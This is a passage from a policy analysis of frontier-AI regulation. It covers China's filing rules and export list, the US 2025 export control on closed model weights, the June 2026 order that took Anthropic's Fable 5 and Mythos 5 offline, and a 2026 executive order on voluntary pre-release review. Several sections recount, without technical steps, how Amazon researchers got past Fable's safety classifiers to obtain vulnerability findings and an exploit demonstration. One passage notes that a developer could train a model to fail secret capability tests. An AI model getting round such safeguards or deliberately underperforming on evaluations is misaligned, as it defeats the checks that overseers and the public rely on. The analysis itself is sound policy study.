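But the CAC has an easier job than a regulator of catastrophic risk would. A company's own staff can write 2,000 questions and grade the answers. Testing whether a model can attack a hospital network takes specialists and realistic test environments, and can still miss the worst behaviour, as Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview did. The pass mark would also have to be stricter, because a 10% failure rate may be tolerable for biased or defamatory answers but not for working instructions to make a pathogen. Proposals in other countries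 to license frontier models are mostly about catastrophic risks, and the Chinese record offers little evidence on whether a regulator could test for them in two months.

### Models that never need a filing

The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model far more capable than any on sale and have its engineers use it daily for a year without filing anything. California, by contrast, asks large developers for summaries of the risks they find in internal use.

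It is less clear whether a company needs approval to sell only to other businesses. The Measures count a company that offers its model through a programming interface as a provider. But if its only customers are factories that use the model to schedule repairs, the service hardly reaches the public and has little capacity to mobilise it.

The Measures also do not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad. If a service comes into China from abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

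The largest gap concerns published weights. The Measures regulate services, and downloadable weights are not obviously a service. DeepSeek needed to file its chatbot, but it had no clear duty under the Measures to file before publishing the weights behind it. A company that later used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would need its own filing, but nobody could recall the copies already published.

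### The export list and the planned AI law

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls that would apply to some of these cases. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

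One duty began at once and applies until the final list takes effect. A company must register with the ministry before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The duty also covers exports already under way on 16 October.

Once the list is in force, the ministry could restrict exports as well as collect information. Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. The prohibited group includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the restricted group includes AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). These entries address dangerous capabilities much more directly than the filing tests do. The ministry says it wants to guard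 against technology getting out of control or spreading improperly (JRJ, 2026, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*).

The draft leaves most ordinary business alone:

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
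| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence, normally granted on application |
| Serves foreign users through an app, website or programming interface | Not controlled |

Technology that is already public is exempt. Under an automatic licence, the commerce ministry would learn about a new open-weight model before its release, which doesn't happen under the filing system, but it would have little opportunity to stop the release. The draft also restricts only where a technology can go, so a company could still build an AI hacking tool and use it inside China without asking the ministry.

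Only a new law is likely to give officials power over training and internal use. China has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency had already promised in July to speed up the law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

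"Whole life cycle" could include training runs and models that a company never releases. A standard for those stages would give the government real power only if the law let officials inspect a model before launch and stop work on it if it failed. Wang did not mention such a power and gave no date for the law.

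## The 2025 export control on closed model weights

In January 2025, 21 months before China proposed its export controls on AI, the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its own export control list. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. The department made the change a week before President Biden left office, as a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted exports of AI chips. The department never enforced the rule. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule.

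### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate technology exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list of goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code, describes an item and sets out which destinations require a licence. Some exports qualify for a licence exception under BIS's *Part 740*, which lets a company export without a licence if it meets stated conditions. Otherwise, the company must apply for a licence, and BIS often announces in advance whether it will presume approval or denial.

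Two further rules widen the meaning of an export. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign employee, the deemed export rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A product made in another country may also need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or equipment, under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule.

### What the entry covered

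Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. SB 53 uses almost the same figure. BIS counted operations more strictly than the European Commission. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also private, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a private model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could therefore have come under the control.

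A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country, unless an exception applied. The control applied whether or not the model was on sale, so it covered models in internal use. It did not cover a snapshot saved at 9 × 10^25 operations.

The foreign direct product rule for weights applied to weights that anyone, American or not, trained abroad on controlled American chips (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). For example, an Indian company that trained a large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia's best chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to its own office in Singapore.

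### Why published weights were exempt

The control did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. American export rules generally exclude published technology and software, an exclusion that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links to the free-speech values of the First Amendment. Oddly, this meant that a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could lawfully have published them to the whole world.

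A company could also fine-tune a published model in private and export the result without a licence, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total training operations, whichever was higher.

Controlling a closed model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an equally good open one, so BIS let the threshold rise as open models improved. It could rise to the estimated number of operations a developer would need to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published methods. Capability was measured by widely used benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was free of the control. For example, if matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a developer could send a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 anywhere that other export rules allowed. To give exporters some certainty, BIS provided that the threshold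 would not fall as methods improved. A developer could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

A developer with secret, unusually efficient methods might have trained the best model in the world with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the control would not have applied to that model.

### Exempt companies and secure storage

BIS listed 18 places besides the United States for favourable treatment: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the EU. For weights, where a company had its headquarters mattered more than where it had its data centre. Under the licence exception, a company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 could hold controlled weights almost anywhere except China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. If a recipient had its headquarters outside the group, BIS would presume that a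 licence should be denied, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

The rule also exempted most of the developers' staff. Companies based in the group needed no licence under it for deemed exports to their permanent employees, so an Indian engineer in San Francisco could keep working on the weights.

To use the exception, a company had to keep the weights in a facility that met the security conditions referred to in eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Each year an accredited outside assessor had to confirm that the facility met a strict federal cybersecurity standard. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military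 or intelligence services.

The operator also had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to them. If the permitted rate would let a thief extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only answers users' queries. A thief could extract a two-terabyte model in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

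### A data centre in São Paulo

A San Francisco developer might want to run a closed model in São Paulo to give Brazilian customers faster responses. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, far more than any open model used. If BIS had enforced the rule, whether the developer could run the model there would have depended mainly on who would hold the weights.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the rule |
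|---|---|
| Copies the weights to its own data centre in São Paulo, which meets the security conditions | Exception applies, with no application to BIS |
| Copies them to its own data centre there, which does not meet the conditions | Needs a licence |
| Gives them to a German cloud company with a secure data centre there | Exception applies |
| Gives them to a Brazilian cloud company | Needs a licence, which BIS would presume to deny |
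| Keeps them in Virginia and serves Brazilians online | No restriction |
| Publishes them | No restriction |

The chips would probably have been harder for the developer to arrange than the weights. The chips needed separate authorisation, and even an American operator with BIS's broadest approval could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group.

The control could not have stopped the developer from launching the model in the United States. The developer could have trained it, used it internally, sold it to Americans and answered queries from abroad without moving the weights across a border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule covered weights, not access to a running model. The exception's security conditions didn't apply to weights kept in the United States either, so they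 would have created no new duty to protect those weights from theft.

BIS could have prevented a developer from selling its weights to a company outside the group or copying them to a poorly guarded data centre abroad. It could have done so before or after the model's release, as long as it acted before the weights were transferred.

### Arguments for and against the control

The government's main reason for the control was that advanced models could help hostile states and criminals. In the rule's preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces, BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS also expected the same models to bring large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations held them under secure conditions,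 which helps to explain why it wrote a broad exception.

The Trump administration called the whole rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nvidia also opposed it, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. Companies warned that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound. These complaints apply much more to the chip limits than to the control on weights, because foreign customers could still have paid to use American models online. Developers would have lost business from customers who wanted to hold the weights themselves, perhaps because those customers didn't trust an American company with their data.

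Allies outside the group had reason to be angry. The list omitted Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Austria. A German company could have held a closed American model's weights under the exception, but a Polish one would have faced a presumption of denial. In the rule's defense, an American or German company would still have been free to run the model in Warsaw. Polish customers would then have had the service but not control over it, which many governments want for the AI systems they depend on.

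Some critics of export controls think restricting closed weights is futile while open models keep improving. The rising threshold partly addresses this objection, because it released closed models from the control as open ones caught up. If open developers were a year behind, the control would have kept the best weights away from hostile states for about a year. That delay could be useful if a model is good at finding software flaws, because defenders could spend the year repairing them. But the control did not slow open developers, and an American company could end the delay at any time by publishing its own weights.

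The evidence for a threshold of 10^26 was thin. The two models that Epoch AI put above it in mid-2025 both came out after BIS issued the rule, so officials were setting a limit for models they could not yet test. They also used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The docket recorded 67 comments by mid-May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

BIS had a fair reason not to wait for better evidence, since it could not have controlled weights that had already gone abroad. The rising threshold would have corrected a limit that was too low once open models caught up, but not one that was too high. If a closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had turned out to be dangerous, BIS would have had to issue a new rule or send its developer a letter.

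### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, including its control on weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement had stopped enforcement but that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completed a new rulemaking. Commerce told the office that it had only started the process. Its announcement was inconsistent, with the web version referring to a rescission it had "announced" and the PDF to one it had "initiated". Many lawyers have since written as if the announcement legally ended the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay mistakenly says that BIS rescinded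 it in May 2025, and Rozenshtein mistakenly says that President Trump did so immediately on his return to office.

The office also concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. This conclusion did not lead BIS to enforce the control. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) still described BIS as taking a "non-enforcement approach" in mid-2026, and 4E091 was still on the control list on 12 August.

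The Commerce Department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) also describes that day's interim final rule as reversing the Diffusion Rule. The new rule mostly concerns chips. It restores earlier licence requirements for them and adds a control on data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's announcement (2026) does not mention model weights, so the deletion of 4E091 is an inference from the reported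 repeal of the whole rule.

The control on weights, 4E091, was law for 22 months without BIS enforcing it. It was still law in June 2026, when officials decided to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreigners. They sent the company a letter instead of using 4E091, which would have been little use because ordinary users of those models never received the weights.

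## The June 2026 export order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night no customer could use either. The Commerce Department had sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use them. According to Rozenshtein, officials had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

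### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic built Fable 5 for general use and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), company staff, outside testers, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute together spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic also told the government several times about the planned launch, and that the government did not object.

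On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the White House that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to take the model down, but he did not agree to do so.

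In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He gave no reason for the restriction, which would last until further notice, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

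In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so American customers could still legally use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It shut off both models for everyone, and Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the order would have done much less damage if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities, which it had chosen not to do.

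### The exemption, the reversal and the terms

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list included about 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Anti-Abuse. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew all the controls in a third letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

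| Who wanted to use which model | 12 June letter | 26 June letter | 30 June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| American customers, Fable 5 | No licence needed, but Anthropic had shut it off | Still shut off | No licence needed |
| Foreign customers, Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign employees of listed organisations, Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
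| Anthropic's foreign employees, Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Anthropic's foreign employees, Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |

Because of the second letter, for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the version with fewer safeguards but needed a licence for the safer one.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier. The company says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised that if a future model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, selected government bodies will get early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks (ways of getting past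 a model's safeguards) and to set aside computing power for government testing and research. Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but these promises, which no statute required, concern every major model Anthropic releases from now on. After 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners should get Mythos 5.

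### What the two sides say happened

The administration says Anthropic released a model with a serious flaw and would not deal with it. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story, a White House official says that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the flaw could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials were also baffled that Amodei, who had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, would not take a model offline over a known weakness.

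Anthropic says the flaw was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. People close to the company also deny that it refused to help. One told Politico that the White House had simply given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, "with no details on the actual threat".

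On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic named the models it had tested, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. The government has published little evidence to the contrary. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials knew that Fable's safeguards restricted access to a much more capable hacking model, and on Friday afternoon they could not be sure that a hostile user would get no further than Amazon had.

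The conflicting accounts of the calls can be reconciled. According to Politico, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. Officials who wanted it offline first could fairly call that a refusal, and Anthropic could fairly say that it had never refused to fix a problem, since it had not yet seen the details.

The flaw may not have been the whole reason. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use and had fewer safeguards to break. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said on the night of the order that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. A new classifier could not have met that condition. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns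 about Chinese access* describes a further worry that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied.

### The legal argument for the order

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a specified export. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, and they often come before wider public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering every foreign person in the world has no precedent.

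One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (a) requires the government to identify these technologies through a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and State (U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*).

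S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the other three departments do review. He may be describing BIS's practice correctly, but if interim controls can apply only to technologies identified through the interagency process, the government would have to show that the process had already identified advanced AI models.

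The other ground, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is a BIS regulation that lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the concern seems a much weaker reason to require a licence for a hospital in Norway. The government might answer that a foreign customer could pass on its access or act as a front, but an American customer could do the same, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

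Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the regulations control. It clearly was doing so with some of its staff. Model weights are the technology itself, so giving a French engineer in San Francisco access to them is probably an export to France under the deemed export rule.

### Whether using a model online is a "release"

A Fable user in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer but not the model's weights. To control that exchange, the government has to treat it as a release of the technology.

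BIS's past positions support the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, as Mayer Brown notes. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

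Congress also appears to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. This is not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, it would cover remote access only to items that the regulations already control, so BIS would still have to explain why a model is such an item.

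The government would probably argue that the customer does receive technology. One argument is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, training its own model on the answers to gain some of the capability without the weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule does not cover releases of object code. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one. The comparison is weaker for customers abroad, because the object code exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States.

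The better reply is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the customer receives the answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four American developers. When asked straightforward questions, every model produced information on at least one type of military equipment that the separate export rules for arms would probably cover. The article argues that the developer is the exporter in such cases and may be liable even when a user tricked the model.

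This theory fits the law better than it fits Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models rather than particular answers and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use. Most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein argues that to block all foreign use on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about Fable's flaw. The government would have an easier case against Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

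Anthropic might also have claimed the regulations' exemption for widely available software, but its case would have been weak because the public could use Fable without being able to copy it. Overall, the letter's legal basis was strong for employees who handled the weights but weak for online customers, who were the reason Lutnick sent it.

### The Legion LegalTech case

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act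 (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions. IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argues that Fable's answers qualify.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling had been publicly reported by early December. A judge may decide there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could reply that BIS might do the same again, and Kessler's testimony to the House committee would support that argument. He warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that bypasses the government's voluntary process. Anthropic had more to gain from a ruling than any customer did, but it complied and negotiated.

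### A fast power without published criteria

The letter took effect faster than any other measure a government has used on a frontier developer. Less than five hours after it arrived, a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was offline worldwide. By comparison, the European Commission normally gives a provider at least ten working days to respond before ordering a withdrawal.

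BIS moved this quickly by skipping most of the usual steps. It published no criteria, so Anthropic could not have known in advance which test result would lead to a letter, and other developers could not tell whether they were next. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that OpenAI received no letter even though its GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. According to Axios, an official answered that other models did not reach the level of capability that Mythos had set. The distinction is sensible, but officials offered it after the shutdown and have not said how they measure that level.

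It is also unclear who made the technical judgment. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center could hold that view and still have judged the remaining risk too high in June, but nobody outside the government can check whether it did without a published assessment.

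The order suited the problem badly because an export control can require a licence for foreigners, but it cannot make a company repair a model or switch it off. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have kept the flawed model online for every American, including criminals, while shutting out a British bank that wanted to protect its own software. Many of the people who lost access were cybersecurity defenders. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook.

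Anthropic could apply to BIS for a licence, but its main option was to persuade Lutnick to narrow or withdraw the requirement, which he could do with another letter. Members of Congress could only ask questions. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary entry on its control list with technical thresholds for all developers. BIS could still act quickly, and companies would know what to test for.

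Amodei and Anthropic do not oppose the power itself. Anthropic's statement on the night of the order said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Without such a statute, an official who honestly believed Fable was dangerous had few ways to act on 12 June other than the export order.

### Whether the letter could have come before launch

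An is-informed letter does not require a public release. BIS uses these letters to stop exports before they happen, and officials had already considered one for Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without being threatened.

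If Lutnick had sent the same letter on 8 June, the day before the launch, the only foreigners immediately affected would have been Anthropic employees and partners with early access. The legal case would have been strongest as applied to employees who handled the weights. The letter would also have blocked the planned launch in practice, because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationalities. Given a few months, the company might have built such a check and released Fable to Americans only.

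The letter would have removed foreign engineers from the work, including some who were building the safeguards, but Anthropic could still have trained the model further and let its American employees use it every day. The letter might not have applied at all to a developer that planned to publish its weights, because the export rules generally exclude published technology.

On 8 June, officials had the legal authority to act but no finding to justify using it. Government testers had examined Fable and raised no objection, and the White House received Amazon's report two days after the release. BIS could act before a launch only if someone found a weakness while the model was still private, and the government's best source of such findings is the early access that developers give voluntarily.

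## Voluntary pre-release review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to get the government early access to such models. Under the order, US agencies test how good new models are at cyberattacks, and developers can let officials examine the most capable ones before release, but they don't have to take part. The order also contains a clause about licensing, which would require developers to get a public authority's approval before training or deploying a model.

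Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. One important change cut the government's time with a model from up to 90 days to 30, though some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. The Commerce Department runs both an AI testing centre and the export controls it used against Anthropic ten days later.

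### Which models qualify

The review applies to covered frontier models, which are defined solely by their hacking ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark. The NSA's director then sets the threshold after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director also rules on individual models. Someone must do so, because developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and the NSA's director is the most likely person.

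A developer can calculate a model's training operations before renting the chips, but not its score on a secret test. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, and the tasks may themselves describe useful methods of attack. But the secrecy will make it hard for companies to plan for a designation, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

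A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists narrow criteria as a possible gap in the scheme, along with developers declining to take part and reviews being too short to find the risks.

The order also does little about internal use. The government's access period counts back from the date when a developer plans to give the model to outsiders, and a company that keeps a model in-house has no such date. The company could still volunteer the model, but the order contains no request that it do so.

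### Thirty days before the trusted partners

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although many summaries describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer plans to give those partners access on 1 October, the government can have the model from 1 September. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public launch, so the whole process could take five weeks or several months.

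The government also helps to choose the partners, who are meant to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems while few others have it. The order supports this with a Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps to distribute the patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

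So the order mostly helps prepare other people's computers for the model. It doesn't let officials require the developer to change the model, and it has no rule for what happens if they think the model is too dangerous to release. Officials can still make requests, as they did with Anthropic in June.

Thirty days is probably long enough to run a benchmark and look for obvious weaknesses in the safeguards, but it is a short time to repair flaws across thousands of hospitals and utilities. Testers may also miss behaviour that appears only in long use, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. The 90 days in the draft would have helped with both problems, but would have placed a greater burden on companies that now release models every few months.

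Participation carries risks for developers too. The Congressional Research Service expects them to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety tests. It also warns that sensitive details about models could attract attackers once collected in federal systems. The order calls for protections against leaks, theft by insiders and misuse of companies' intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework.

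### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They completed it in August, but the administration did not publish it. On 9 September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems.

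Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from the order, which says the framework must let developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to select the partners. The public doesn't know what officials do with a worrying result, who tells the developer, how long a public launch should wait, or whether a company can contest a designation. The order provides no new money, so it is also unclear how much testing the agencies can afford.

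The reasons for classifying the benchmark don't apply to these rules, because publishing a deadline or the name of the official who handles objections wouldn't help an attacker. Publication would matter most to new developers, which can't otherwise find out the terms on which their larger rivals deal with the government.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models for testing before and after their public release. Those agreements did not require the results to be published either, and they did not cover other frontier developers. The larger change in 2026 was that a developer held back a launch while the government finished its review.

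### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government first and, on 26 June, began the limited release that officials had requested. The framework was not due for another five weeks, so OpenAI followed the order's general sequence before any rules were finished.

On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. For a short time, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each had a new model that only listed organisations could use. The government had seen OpenAI's list and approved Anthropic's.

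The reported "green light" for a broad launch came in July, after more government testing. The White House denied that it was a permission. The review most clearly affected when the public got GPT-5.6 and who got it first.

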